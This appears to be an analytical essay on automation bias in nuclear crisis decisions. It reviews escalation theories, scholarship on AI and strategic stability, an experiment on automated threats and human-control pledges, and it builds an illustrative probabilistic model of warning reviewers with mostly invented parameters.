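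Davis and colleagues at RAND planned to study whether human teams in a wargame would decide differently if the program suggested a decision and explained its reasons. They expected people to overrule the program sometimes, and even to laugh at it. The experiment would measure how much the program influenced people, but not how often they were wrong to follow it, because few decisions in a superpower crisis have a known right answer. In 1989 Davis wrote that policymakers should not use the models to choose what to do in a real crisis.

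### Do theories usually stop at the top?

| Theory or model | Can subordinates change the outcome? | Can machines be wrong? | Does people's reliance on machines vary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allison | Yes, through routines | Not a theme | No |
| Posen | Yes, through war plans | Only as part of the fog of war | No |
| Perrow and Sagan | Yes | Yes | In some cases, but not as part of the theory |
| Blair | Yes, by judging warnings | Yes | Indirectly, through the time left to check |
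| Feaver | Yes, by refusing orders or acting without them | Yes, in weapons and locks | No |
| Jervis | Mostly when a rival misreads their acts | Not a theme | No |
| Kertzer and colleagues | Possible, but groups were as biased as individuals | No | No |
| RAND's wargames | Yes, mainly theatre commanders | Only as a leader's wrong picture of events | No, though RAND planned a related experiment |

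Kahn and colleagues wrote in their West Point study that future models may need to include lower levels of command than international relations theories typically examine. They gave no source for this description of the field. It fits the bargaining models that descend from Fearon's, and the data of Douglass and colleagues suggest that it also fits some statistical work. But it is too broad as a description of escalation theories in general, since well-known work by Allison, Posen, Sagan, Blair and Feaver gives subordinates a central role.

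However, a handful of famous books can't disprove a claim about what theories "typically" do. Testing it properly would require counting published theories and noting which levels of command they cover. Kahn and colleagues also acknowledge elsewhere in the article that diplomats and military officers, as well as leaders, make the decisions that shape world politics. Their footnote is probably best read as a comment on models that predict how crises and wars end, and those models do mostly leave subordinates out.

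The larger omission, in the last column of the table, is how the software's track record affects officers' trust in it. Suppose two warning centres have the same routines, staff and deadlines, but one has software that gives a false alarm every week and the other has software that has not made a mistake in five years. The experiments on automation bias suggest that officers in the second centre would be more likely to believe a false alarm. Allison's routines and Blair's deadlines are the same in both centres, so neither theory predicts this difference.

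## What do scholars expect machine advice to do to crises?

Scholars who write about AI and crises mostly ask how AI will affect strategic stability, meaning the absence of pressure to strike first. They have very little evidence. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, finds it hard to make even a weak empirical claim about nuclear weapons and better algorithms. Most predictions therefore rely on reasoning about how a piece of software could lead to a war or help avert one, and each assumes that a person will react to the software in a particular way.

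### How machine advice could make war more likely

Erskine and Miller say that people mistake the fluent text of language models for the result of careful thought. They worry that leaders will make the same mistake and defer to AI even more than people already defer to computers. In a crisis, a president could approve recommendations that nobody in the room can understand or check.

This chain requires leaders to trust the advice more than they should. Ordinary people did this with language models in the experiments with film questions, but none of the experiments described earlier tested heads of government, who have advisers to argue with. Erskine and Miller also expect the 18 organisations in the US intelligence community to develop their own AI systems, which could leave a president with several conflicting assessments. They see this as a further complication, but it could also help by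 giving the president a reason to question each assessment.

Assaad and Williams (2026), in *Technology and tactics*, imagine a system that advises a leader on whether to use force. Some of its models search sensor data for signs of fighting, and others search intelligence reports and the news for anything unusual. Together they produce a threat assessment, which the leader reads and other models use to suggest military plans. A mistake in the assessment therefore reaches the leader twice, first in the assessment and then in the plans, and a plan that fits the mistake may seem to confirm it.

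Some of this system's faults would be hard to notice. Its model of enemy movements was trained on peacetime data, so it might fail just as war approached. Its incoming data also arrive with different delays, so an assessment might combine a new sensor reading with a week-old report and describe a situation that never existed.

Assaad and Williams think that people who can't see how software reaches its conclusions often trust it either completely or not at all. Training can correct this by showing people where a system fails, but nobody can fully rehearse a decision to go to war. The argument gives good reason to expect leaders to trust these systems too much or too little, but not to expect them to accept false warnings more often than they dismiss true ones.

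Software could also mislead its users even when it works as designed. In *Waltzing into uncertainty*, Zatsepina (2026) compares Western and Russian ideas of deterrence. In the West, deterrence usually means threatening to respond to an attack. The Russian term, *sderzhivanie*, is closer to "restraining" and includes active steps to limit an opponent before it acts. If Russia moved missiles as a warning, software that relies on Western assumptions might classify the move as preparation for an attack, and Russian software might then misclassify NATO's reaction.

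Zatsepina acknowledges that Western analysts already misread Russia. Software makes this worse only if leaders believe it more readily than they believe analysts, or have less time to question it. Zatsepina thinks both could happen, especially if the software's recommendation matches what a leader already suspects. In that case the software would mainly make the leader more certain. The article is a study of doctrine, and Zatsepina makes no claim about how far Russia has put AI into its nuclear forces.

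Johnson, who applies Posen's theory of inadvertent escalation to AI, warns that better surveillance and more accurate conventional weapons could convince a nuclear-armed state that a rival can find and destroy its missiles. The state might then fire them early in a conventional war to avoid losing them, even if nobody had received bad advice. Suppose it has 20 mobile launchers. A leader who expects 15 to survive an attack can wait while officers check a doubtful warning, but one who expects only two to survive could lose almost everything by waiting.

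This danger depends on how good the leader thinks the rival's AI is. Johnson reports that Chinese analysts tend to overestimate American military AI, often because they use outdated or inaccurate figures. This error differs from automation bias because the American systems don't advise the Chinese analysts, so training Chinese officers to question their own software would not correct it.

Horowitz doubts that AI will expose nuclear forces so easily. An attacker would have to find launchers across a large country, pass on their locations and hit them all before they moved again. Tracking submarines would require better batteries and smaller electronics as well as better software.

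### Could machine advice make crises safer?

Machine advice could also prevent mistakes. Johnson suggests that AI could reduce false alarms and could help China tell whether an incoming American attack was nuclear or conventional. Horowitz adds that faster detection would give leaders more time to think. This assumes they would use the extra minutes to think and check. The Iran war is a discouraging precedent because US forces used faster software to strike more targets and reportedly skipped checks.

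Horowitz, who oversaw emerging capabilities at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, also points out that armed forces have good reasons to be careful. They want their systems to work, they test them, and they dislike giving up control of their most destructive weapons. But the US Army also wanted Patriot to work, and it still taught crews to rely on it too much.

People's trust in a technology may change as it matures. Horowitz describes an early "automation bias period", in which people expect more from a technology than it can do. Disappointments and accidents then lead to a "trust gap period", in which the technology improves but people still distrust it. In the American Civil War, for example, leading Union generals preferred muzzle-loading rifles even though breech-loading rifles were already mature. With enough experience, people reach a "calibrated period". If this is right, scholars who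 fear automation bias and scholars who fear that commanders will ignore good warnings could both be correct, at different times.

People reach the calibrated period only if they find out when the machine was right. Analysts who label vehicles in drone footage can often find this out, but real attacks are too rare to teach officers how well a nuclear warning system detects them. The earlier experiments also found that experience with accurate software can make people less careful.

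Horowitz accepts that a little too much distrust of machine advice might help protect against a false warning of missile attack. That makes sense only when there is time to check the warning.

### States that fear losing their nuclear weapons

A state has a secure second strike if it can absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate. Nikita Lalwani, in an interview with 80,000 Hours, calls this the cornerstone of nuclear deterrence. Horowitz predicts that states confident in their second strike will take fewer risks with AI, because they gain little from extra speed. States that fear a disarming attack may accept unreliable automation to respond faster. Senior American officials have shown little enthusiasm for AI in core nuclear functions, but Vladimir Putin spoke in 2018 of developing an underwater drone with a nuclear warhead, and Russian sources have discussed uncrewed nuclear bombers.

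These examples fit the prediction, but they also fit another of Horowitz's suggestions, that authoritarian leaders may automate because they distrust their own soldiers. Russia is both authoritarian and worried about American conventional strength, so its choices can't show which motive matters more. An authoritarian state with very secure nuclear forces, or a democracy with vulnerable ones, would be a better test.

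The prediction also concerns only what governments build. A secure state could install warning software for sensible reasons, and its officers could still come to trust it too much. Its security would help if the software raised a false alarm, because a leader who believed the alarm would be under less pressure to act before someone found the mistake.

### Why better predictions make judgment more valuable

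In *Prediction and Judgment*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) use economics to argue that AI makes prediction cheaper, which raises the value of the good data and clear judgment needed alongside it. Georgia Tech's summary of the article describes judgment as determining the best way to act in line with goals and values.

Suppose software correctly estimates a 10% chance of attack, and a leader must decide whether to mobilise. Mobilising will needlessly provoke the rival if no attack is coming. If being caught unprepared would be 20 times as bad as a needless provocation, the leader should mobilise, because 10% of 20 is more than 90% of 1. If it would be only five times as bad, the leader should not, even though the prediction is the same. Software that recommends mobilising must include some comparison of these harms, so a leader who accepts the recommendation also accepts someone else's judgement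 of how bad each would be.

The article's abstract, which Mind Matters (2022) quotes, predicts that armed forces will become more complex as they try to manage data and judgment, and that their enemies will target both. It also predicts uncertainty and organisational friction more than rapid robotic wars. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence in war*, an earlier paper by the same scholars, says machines may replace human decision-makers where a problem is well defined and relevant data are plentiful, neither of which is true of a decision to go to war.

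Goldfarb and Lindsay address a different question from Erskine and Miller, and both pairs could be right, because judgment may become more valuable even as leaders exercise less of it.

### Automating a threat on purpose

A leader might also deliberately hand a decision to a machine to make a nuclear threat easier to believe. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, tested whether automation makes such threats more effective.

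They asked British citizens and members of parliament to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. In the scenario, Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia. In one version, people keep control of the launch. In the other, AI will launch the attack automatically if Russia's warning systems detect NATO missiles or strike aircraft. British and American intelligence agencies confirm that this automatic system is on.

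| Effect of automating the threat | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Expected chance of nuclear use if NATO attacks | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No clear difference (about 39% in both versions) |
| Support for a NATO attack | Lower | No clear difference | About 9 points lower |
| Expected risk of a mistaken launch | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No clear difference |

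In the first survey, 20% of people who read about the automated threat strongly opposed defying it, compared with 10.9% of those who read about the ordinary threat. Even so, 42% to 47% of people supported military action. The second survey left out a sentence saying that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. People still found the automated threat more believable, but the difference in their support for military action was no longer statistically significant.

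The MPs were less willing to defy the automated threat even though they thought it no more likely to lead to nuclear use. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimate of that risk for the automated system, or may have thought voters would more easily forgive them for backing down. Each MP read both versions, so the contrast may have encouraged some to give different answers.

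The public's answers suggest a weakness in automated threats. A threat gives its target a reason to obey only if obeying is safer than defying it. In the first survey, automation raised the expected chance of nuclear use by 12.3 points if NATO attacked, but it raised the expected chance of a mistaken launch by slightly more even if NATO held back. If respondents meant those numbers literally, automation did not increase the safety NATO would gain by obeying. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that fear of an accident could itself encourage a target to back down, but that would make sense only if backing down led Russia to switch the system off.

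In the scenario, intelligence agencies confirmed that the system was on. A real government would have to convince its rival of this, which could be difficult because the rival might suspect that someone could still override the launch.

An automated threat works only if the rival knows about it, so a leader who deliberately takes this risk has to publicize it. But automation bias is usually hidden. When a watch officer trusts warning software too much, the leader may not know, and the rival almost certainly doesn't. The state then runs a higher risk of war without gaining any bargaining power.

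A single system can involve both problems. The Soviet Union developed Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, so it could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. Once activated, the system checked for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and for a working link to the leadership. If it detected an explosion and no link, it transferred launch authority to a lower-level official in a bunker. Accounts differ on whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. As described, the threat of retaliation depended on how much that official trusted the system. The official might have doubted correct readings and failed to retaliate, or accepted false ones and started a nuclear war.

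### What do pledges of human control settle?

Several governments have promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. Erskine and Miller list the main statements:

- In 2022 the United States promised to keep a human in the loop "for all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The Pentagon repeated this in 2024.
- Also in 2022, Britain, France and the United States jointly pledged to maintain human control.
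- In September 2024, 61 states supported a non-binding document, agreed at a summit in Seoul, that called for human control and involvement.
- In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that decisions to use nuclear weapons should remain under human control.

At the end of January 2026, Schwartz and Horowitz wrote that the United States, China, Britain and France had each made some public commitment, while Russia had not. None of these promises is a treaty, and all the American ones date from the Biden administration, so a later government could drop them fairly easily. The lack of a Russian pledge doesn't show that Russia plans to automate its launches. Zatsepina quotes Russian defence ministry experts who in 2021 wanted AI to support nuclear decisions and officials to keep the final say.

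A government that keeps its promise can't build a system that launches by itself, so it also can't make the automated threat in the British experiments. Rivals would struggle to verify that the government is keeping its promise because, as Horowitz notes, nobody can directly observe how autonomous a system is.

The promises do much less to influence what the person in control believes. The American wording is relatively strong, because "informing" a decision plausibly covers officers who handle warnings as well as the president. It would keep a human in Petrov's role, but it doesn't guarantee that officer the safeguards the ICRC proposed for users of such systems. A government could keep its promise even if its officers confirmed every alert within ten seconds.

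Officers may not realise that they have skipped a check. In 2019, when American experts proposed giving AI control of nuclear weapons, *Strangelove redux* in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists described a study of pilots who said they would never trust an automated engine-fire warning without other evidence. In a simulator they trusted the warning alone, and afterwards they said there had been other evidence when there had been none. *AI-nuclear integration*, a summary of an undergraduate thesis, describes a survey experiment that put people in a situation like Petrov's with an AI adviser, and presents the results as support for the worry that AI could be destabilising even with humans in the loop.

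According to research that Zatsepina cites, the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, all nuclear powers, stress human control but differ on AI's role in early warning and decision support. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that fear of AI launching nuclear weapons has led researchers and policymakers to neglect more realistic threats. Erskine and Miller similarly complain that international rules mostly concern battlefield weapons and rarely cover software that advises leaders on whether to fight.

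Horowitz proposes an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on a Cold War agreement about incidents at sea. States would share information about such systems, which might stop a rival from mistaking a software failure for a deliberate attack. Sharing information would help only if the rival believed the explanation, and in 1988 Iran's leaders did not believe the United States when it said it had shot down an Iranian airliner by mistake.

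### Which disagreements depend on how people use machines?

Imagine that everyone in every government and warning centre trusted machines exactly as much as they should. Some of the dangers that scholars describe would shrink, while others would be unaffected:

| Danger | With perfectly calibrated trust | What would help to settle how serious it is |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders defer to AI on whether to fight (Erskine and Miller) | Mostly disappears | How often leaders and their staffs follow wrong advice |
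| Complex software misleads its users (Assaad and Williams) | Shrinks, but users may still lack good information | Whether anyone can measure the software's accuracy before a crisis |
| Software misreads a rival's doctrine (Zatsepina) | Shrinks, but people still misread each other | Whether leaders believe software more than analysts, and how far doctrines differ |
| AI makes nuclear forces seem vulnerable (Johnson) | Remains | How many weapons would survive, and how many leaders think would survive |
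| Insecure states automate their forces (Horowitz) | Remains | What each state builds, and why |
| Leaders automate threats (Schwartz and Horowitz) | Remains | Whether rivals believe the threat and give way |

Better measurements of how officers respond to right and wrong advice would therefore do most to settle the argument about deference. They would provide little evidence about whether sensors can find submarines or whether a leader would gain from building another Dead Hand.

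Force structure can still affect how much people rely on machines. A state that fears losing its missiles gives its officers less time to check a warning, and people with less time tend to rely on machines more. The same officer using the same software could therefore be more likely to accept a false alarm in a country with vulnerable missiles than in one that can wait.

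## How could automation bias be written into a crisis model?

A modeller could add automation bias to a crisis model by placing a chain of people between the sensor and the national leader, each of whom either passes a warning on or stops it. The version below is an illustration with mostly invented numbers, not a published result. It draws on *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, in which Sah and Stiglitz (1986) studied organisations whose members sometimes accept bad projects and reject good ones. They found that an organisation's structure affects how its members' errors combine. In the crisis model, false alarms correspond to bad projects and real warnings to good ones.

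### A false alarm on its way to the leader

Suppose a sensor gives a false alarm on any quiet day with probability f. Each of n reviewers, such as a watch officer, an intelligence analyst and a theatre commander, wrongly passes it on with probability b, the wrong-advice acceptance rate. If the reviewers' errors are independent, the probability that a false alarm reaches the leader on a quiet day is f·bⁿ, since every reviewer must pass it on.

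With f = 0.01, b = 0.18 and n = 3, the probability is 0.01 × 0.18³, or about 0.00006, and the leader would receive a false report about once every 47 years. But if all three rely on the same machine output and err together, the probability is f·b, or 0.0018. This is about 31 times higher, and the leader would receive a false report about once every 18 months.

Reviewers who never speak to each other can still make many of the same errors, because some false alarms are more convincing than others. Suppose one false alarm in ten looks so realistic that each reviewer accepts it 90% of the time, and each reviewer accepts the rest 10% of the time. The average b is still 18%, but extra reviewers now help much less:

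| Reviewers | Independent errors | Some alarms more convincing | Fully shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,800 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| 2 | 324 | 900 | 1,800 |
| 3 | 58 | 738 | 1,800 |
| 5 | 2 | 591 | 1,800 |

*False reports that reach the leader in a million quiet days.*

Orders can also make reviewers' errors coincide. A procedure that requires too much trust in a machine, like the Army's guidance on Patriot, raises b for every reviewer at once.

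### Are real reviewers independent?

*Automation*, Skitka's report on experiments for NASA, compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs on a simulated flying task. An automated aid gave six wrong instructions, which the students could have caught by checking gauges they knew were always right. On average they followed 3.25 of the six, or 54%, and having a second person made no significant difference. If the second student had been an independent check, pairs would have followed only about 1.8. The second student was also doing multiplication problems, which may explain why they caught so little, though staff officers in a crisis are also busy.

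Explaining automation bias to the students reduced the average number of wrong instructions they followed to 2.59, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. Telling them that they must verify instructions had no significant effect. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of such research, concludes that training cannot prevent automation bias in individuals or teams. Skitka's result is compatible with that, since the best-trained students still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. In a chain of three independent reviewers, reducing b from 64% to 43% would eliminate about two thirds of false reports. If the reviewers all made the same errors, it would eliminate only a third.

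Reviewers may do better if they can't see each other's conclusions. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), people searched noisy images for rare targets. Those working alone found about 40% of them. Pairs who couldn't see each other's marks found 71%, slightly more than the 64% expected from two independent inspectors. In another experiment, second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from a reliable colleague. They spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors. But when the colleague began to miss every target, the second inspectors still found about as many as people working alone. Hiding earlier conclusions is therefore a plausible way to keep reviewers independent, but it would not help much if they were all looking at output from the same faulty software.

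Extra reviewers might make an organisation less safe. Sagan, the historian of nuclear close calls, gave three reasons why adding guards can backfire: the guards may all fail in the same way, they may leave the work to each other, and the organisation may take more risks because it feels protected. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* (2008) simulated a simple security system as it gained guards, and the results supported two of these reasons.

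### Why b = 0.18 is only an illustration

The value of 0.18 is the rate at which young members of the public accepted wrong advice in Kahn and colleagues' aircraft task. The rate for cadets was 8.3%, and Skitka's students followed more than half of the wrong instructions they received. These laboratory rates don't transfer to a warning centre, where false alarms are much rarer than wrong advice was in the aircraft task and officers may have other sensors to check. The officers' b could be higher or lower than any of these figures.

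The effect of sharing errors also depends on b. When three reviewers make the same errors, they let through 1/b² times as many false alarms as when they err independently. That factor is about 145 at the cadets' rate but only 3.4 at the rate of Skitka's students. So if officers all come to depend on one system, good officers will see the largest proportional increase in the false alarms they let through.

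### The price of stopping real warnings

Each reviewer also wrongly stops a real warning with probability a, the right-advice rejection rate. If errors are independent, a real warning gets past all n reviewers to the leader with probability (1 − a)ⁿ. With an invented a of 0.10, three reviewers let through 0.9³, or 73%, of the real warnings the sensor gives. If they all make the same errors, they let through 90%. Algorithm aversion therefore blocks more real warnings as the number of independent reviewers grows.

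Changing how many reviewers must agree changes both results. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, analyse this trade-off, including the best size for a committee and how much agreement it should require. In a hierarchy, every level must approve, while in a polyarchy any one member can. For three reviewers the figures are:

| Rule | False alarms that get through | Real warnings that get through |
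|---|---|---|
| All three must pass the warning | 0.6% | 73% |
| Two of the three must pass it | 8.6% | 97% |
| Any one can pass it | 45% | 99.9% |
| All three share one judgement | 18% | 90% |

In this example, requiring two votes out of three makes both missed attacks and false reports less likely than relying on three people who share one judgement. Whether it is better than requiring all three votes depends on how bad a missed attack would be compared with a false report.

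Each reviewer also takes time. In *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018), which models intelligence warnings, an alert that arrives too late counts as a missed one. If a missile will land in ten minutes and three people in turn each spend four minutes checking the alert, even a perfectly accurate review would finish too late to be useful.

The chain starts with an alert, so it does not yet include omission errors. A modeller could add the probability that staff notice an attack when the sensor misses it. In another of Skitka's experiments, students with an automated aid noticed on average 59% of the six events that the aid had failed to flag, while students without one noticed 97%. If a sensor missed 5% of attacks and officers behaved like the students with the aid, about 2% of attacks would get past both the sensor and the officers, compared with 0.15% if the officers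 behaved like the students without it. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for the others.

### What should the leader believe?

The leader learns only that a warning has passed review. How much that should change the leader's mind depends on how likely an attack already was and on whether the reviewers' errors were independent. If the sensor detects 95% of attacks, the chance that a report is real is:

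| What the leader receives | Attack chance was 1 in 1,000 | Attack chance was 1 in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor's alert, with no review | 9% | 83% |
| A report from three independent reviewers | 92% | 99.8% |
| A report from three reviewers who share errors | 32% | 96% |

A leader should act when the chance of attack is above C/(C + L), where C is the harm from acting on a false report and L is the harm from ignoring a real one. If the two harms are equal, the threshold is 50%. On an ordinary day, a leader who wrongly thinks the reviewers were independent will believe the chance of attack is 92%, when it is really 32%, and will act. A leader who knows the reviewers share errors will wait for more evidence.

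In a crisis, where an attack already seemed quite likely, the leader should act on the report whether or not the reviewers share errors, because the chance of attack is at least 96% either way. But false reports arrive 31 times as often if the reviewers share errors, so a mistaken war is more likely.

### How an opponent would respond

A rival that knows about these errors may change its demands. Suppose it can make a moderate demand worth 5, which the other state will accept at once, or a bold one worth 8, which will lead to a month-long standoff. During the standoff, the other state's leader will act on any warning, and the resulting war would be worth −100 to the rival. If the reviewers share errors, the chance of a false warning during the month is 5.3%. The bold demand is then worth 2.3 on average, so the rival makes the moderate one. If the reviewers are independent, the chance is 0.17%,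 and the rival makes the bold demand because it is worth 7.8 on average.

A rival can thus become more careful when it knows that a state relies on machines. This doesn't necessarily help the state, because its own leader faces the same risk of war and may concede more to avoid it.

The rival also has to decide whether to attack or deceive the sensors. In their model of hard-to-trace attacks, Baliga and colleagues show that deterrence depends on how much an attack raises the chance of retaliation. If the leader retaliates after every report, an attack raises that chance by about 69 percentage points with three independent reviewers and 85 points with reviewers who share errors. As long as the rival can't deceive the machine, reviewers who share errors are therefore better at deterring a real attack, even though they produce more false reports.

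If a rival can manipulate what the machine shows, shared reliance on it becomes a weakness, because one false reading misleads everyone who uses it. A rival that wants to attack has a reason to keep warnings off the screen. Baliga and colleagues describe how the Stuxnet computer worm damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear facility for more than a year while the Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetent engineers or sabotage by their own people. European researchers eventually discovered the worm.

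A third state might fake signs of an attack to start a fight between two others. A rival has less reason to fake signs of its own attack, since that could bring retaliation. A single decoy that triggers an alert has an 18% chance of getting past reviewers who share errors, compared with 0.6% for reviewers whose errors are independent. With ten decoys, the chance of at least one success would be 86% against the first group and 6% against the second, if each decoy had the same chance and repeated alarms didn't make officers suspicious. Baliga and colleagues find that the states most likely to be imitated are aggressive ones and those whose attacks are easy to detect and trace. American authorities say that Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics.

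Mistaken attribution can also lead a state to send forces when nobody intended to blame another state. In 1998 the US Defense Department at first attributed intrusions into military networks to Iraq, and the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to originate. The hackers turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

Baliga and colleagues show that a state that can commit to a policy in advance may do best to retaliate less after ambiguous signals. By analogy, a government could announce that it won't act on a warning from a single machine. This would make decoys less useful, but it could encourage a real attack that only one machine would detect.

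### Was the move deliberate?

When a theatre commander moves aircraft because of a false warning, the rival sees the move but not the warning. Suppose a leader deliberately orders such a move one day in 1,000, and every false report also leads to one. About 94% of the moves are then deliberate if the reviewers are independent, but only 36% are if they share errors. A rival that knows the reviewers share errors should usually treat the move as a mistake and wait.

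That restraint could prevent a war, but it also tempts governments to exploit it. If rivals often excuse aircraft movements as software errors, a government can make a real threat and then blame the software if the threat goes badly. A government whose software had really failed would offer the same excuse, so rivals couldn't tell from the excuse alone whether it was true. Sensor logs might help them tell, if the government were willing to reveal what its sensors can do.

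Mistaking a peaceful act for a hostile one also has different consequences from the reverse. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) gives the two mistakes separate rates in a formal model of recurring conflict, where a spell of conflict ends when someone misreads a hostile act as a peaceful one. If that happened 10% of the time, these spells would last ten rounds on average. A crisis model with a single error rate would hide the difference between the two mistakes.

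### Why machine risk doesn't show resolve

An action shows resolve only if a resolved leader is more likely to take it than an unresolved one. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50% chance that a leader is resolved. A resolved leader would put forces on alert in 80% of crises and an unresolved one in 20%. After seeing an alert, the rival should raise its estimate to 80%. If the alert came from a false warning that was equally likely under either kind of leader, the estimate should stay at 50%.

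In practice, the rival may not know whether the leader or a false warning caused an alert. If false warnings put forces on alert in 30% of crises regardless of what the leader wants, an alert should raise the rival's estimate that the leader is resolved to only 66%. Machine errors therefore weaken deliberate signals too, and a resolved leader may have to do something more dangerous to be equally convincing.

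Automation bias is a problem for models of brinkmanship, in which accepting more risk is supposed to show more resolve. In Kenkel and Schram's contest of nerves, the risk of accidental war comes only from actions that the state chooses, so a state that does nothing faces no such risk. If leaders can neither choose nor observe the risk from their own warning centres, the danger of a crisis is no evidence of how much either leader wants to win, because two leaders who both want to back down could be in just as much danger as two who don't. Backing down also reduces the danger less if the same faulty software stays on afterwards.

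### When does the chain change a model's predictions?

A unitary-actor model is good enough if machine errors add the same risk whatever the leader does. In Kenkel and Schram's contest of nerves, the more resolved defender expects a payoff of 0.33 from a cautious response and 0.40 from a bold one. Adding a 5% chance of war to both lowers the payoffs to about 0.26 and 0.33, so the defender still chooses the bold response.

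A modeller who wants only the chance of peace could leave out both the software and the officers, provided that the leaders understand the danger and can only concede or continue. In *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation*, Sorokin and Winter (2026) study two parties who each decide how far to escalate before conceding, while the danger of disaster builds up. If disaster becomes more likely at each level of escalation, both concede earlier, by exactly enough to leave the overall chance of peace unchanged. Nalebuff (1986) gave an earlier version of this result in *Brinkmanship and Nuclear Deterrence*.

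When both parties in Sorokin and Winter's model learn more about what winning is worth to them, the chance of peace rises, from 67% to 79% in one example. Software that helped leaders judge their own stakes could therefore matter in this model, even though a known accident rate doesn't.

The result also fails if leaders misjudge the danger. When winning would give each side twice as much as conceding, and neither has private information about its stakes, Sorokin and Winter's formula gives a 67% chance of peace. Suppose false reports are the only cause of disaster, and both leaders think their officers accept 6% of false alarms when they actually accept 18%. If reviewers share errors, the true risk is three times what the leaders think, and extending the formula to this case gives a 40% chance of peace. If the leaders instead overestimated the risk threefold, the chance would be 86%. If they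 mistook fully shared errors for the independent errors of three reviewers, the chance would be 6%.

The chain also matters if bold actions make leaders more likely to believe false reports. Suppose Kenkel and Schram's bold response starts a month-long standoff in which any report leads to war, while the cautious response doesn't. With independent reviewers, the bold response is worth 0.398 to the defender, who still chooses it. With shared errors, it is worth 0.326, slightly less than the cautious response, so the defender chooses caution. A unitary-actor model could reproduce either choice, but only if the modeller already knew which risk to enter.

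A modeller who used a single accident rate could also misjudge the effect of better software. Suppose a new sensor gives a fifth as many false alarms, but officers trust it more and b doubles to 0.36. If the reviewers share errors, false reports fall by 60%, rather than the 80% expected from the better sensor alone. If their errors are independent, b³ rises eightfold and false reports increase by 60%. The doubling is invented, but the experiments on highly accurate machines suggest that b could rise.

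### What the model needs to know

The illustration depends on these quantities:

| Quantity | Value used | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on quiet days (f) | 1% | Invented |
| Real attacks the sensor detects | 95% | Invented |
| Wrong-advice acceptance rate (b) | 18% | Young members of the public in the aircraft task |
| Right-advice rejection rate (a) | 10% | Invented, since the 44% reported for cadets is not this rate |
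| How far reviewers' errors coincide | From not at all to completely | Invented |
| Number of reviewers, and how many must agree | Three, usually all of them | Invented |
| Attacks missed by the sensor that staff notice | 59% with an aid, 97% without | Skitka's students |
| Time each check takes, and time available | Four minutes and ten minutes | Invented |
| Chance of attack before any report | 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 20 | Invented |
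| Chance of attack at which the leader acts | 50% | Assumes that both mistakes are equally bad |
| How often a leader orders a similar move on purpose | One day in 1,000 | Invented |
| What each side believes about all of these | Varies | Invented |

A modeller can't choose all of these separately, because a more accurate sensor or a shorter deadline may raise b. A study that tests people one at a time also can't show how much their errors overlap. It could find that each of three officers accepts 18% of false alarms, but not whether they accept the same ones.

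## What experiments would such a model need?

Most of the numbers in the illustrative chain of reviewers are invented, but experiments could replace many of them with measurements. Engineers can measure how often a sensor raises false alarms or misses attacks by running it on recorded and simulated data. Measuring how people respond to the sensor requires experiments with soldiers and officers, and their responses to a good warning system are hard to study because it rarely gives them wrong advice.

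### Accepting wrong advice when it is rare

A sensible first study would be large enough to distinguish the rate at which West Point cadets accepted wrong advice (8.3%) from the rate for young members of the public (18.2%), because the difference is big enough to change the model's predictions. In the earlier example of a month-long standoff with shared errors, the defender switches from the bold response to the cautious one when b reaches about 17%. The bold response is worth 0.366 to the defender when b is 8.3% and 0.325 when b is 18.2%, while the cautious response is worth 0.33 either way.

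The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of wrong-advice cases needed in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference that doesn't exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of finding one that does. With p₁ at 0.083 and p₂ at 0.182, n is about 180.

That figure assumes one case per person. Someone who accepts one piece of wrong advice is more likely to accept another, so ten cases from one person provide less information than one case from each of ten people. If answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.2 and each participant sees five pieces of wrong advice, the study needs 324 cases per group, from 65 people. With 20 pieces each, it needs 864 cases per group, from about 43 people.

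If the machine is wrong once in 100 cases, 180 pieces of wrong advice require 18,000 cases per group. At 30 seconds a case, 180 people could each get through 100 cases in 50 minutes. Researchers should give each person exactly one wrong recommendation, because if they left it to chance, about 37% of participants would see none and 26% would see two or more. If the machine were wrong once in 1,000 cases, each person would need more than eight hours to get through 1,000 cases.

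An experiment will probably underestimate b if it takes the shortcut of making the machine wrong more often, as in the aircraft task, where about half the advice was wrong. A person who reviews machine advice is looking for the machine's errors, which are rare, and people are bad at finding rare things. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage search in which cutting the share of bags that contained a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the share of targets that people missed.

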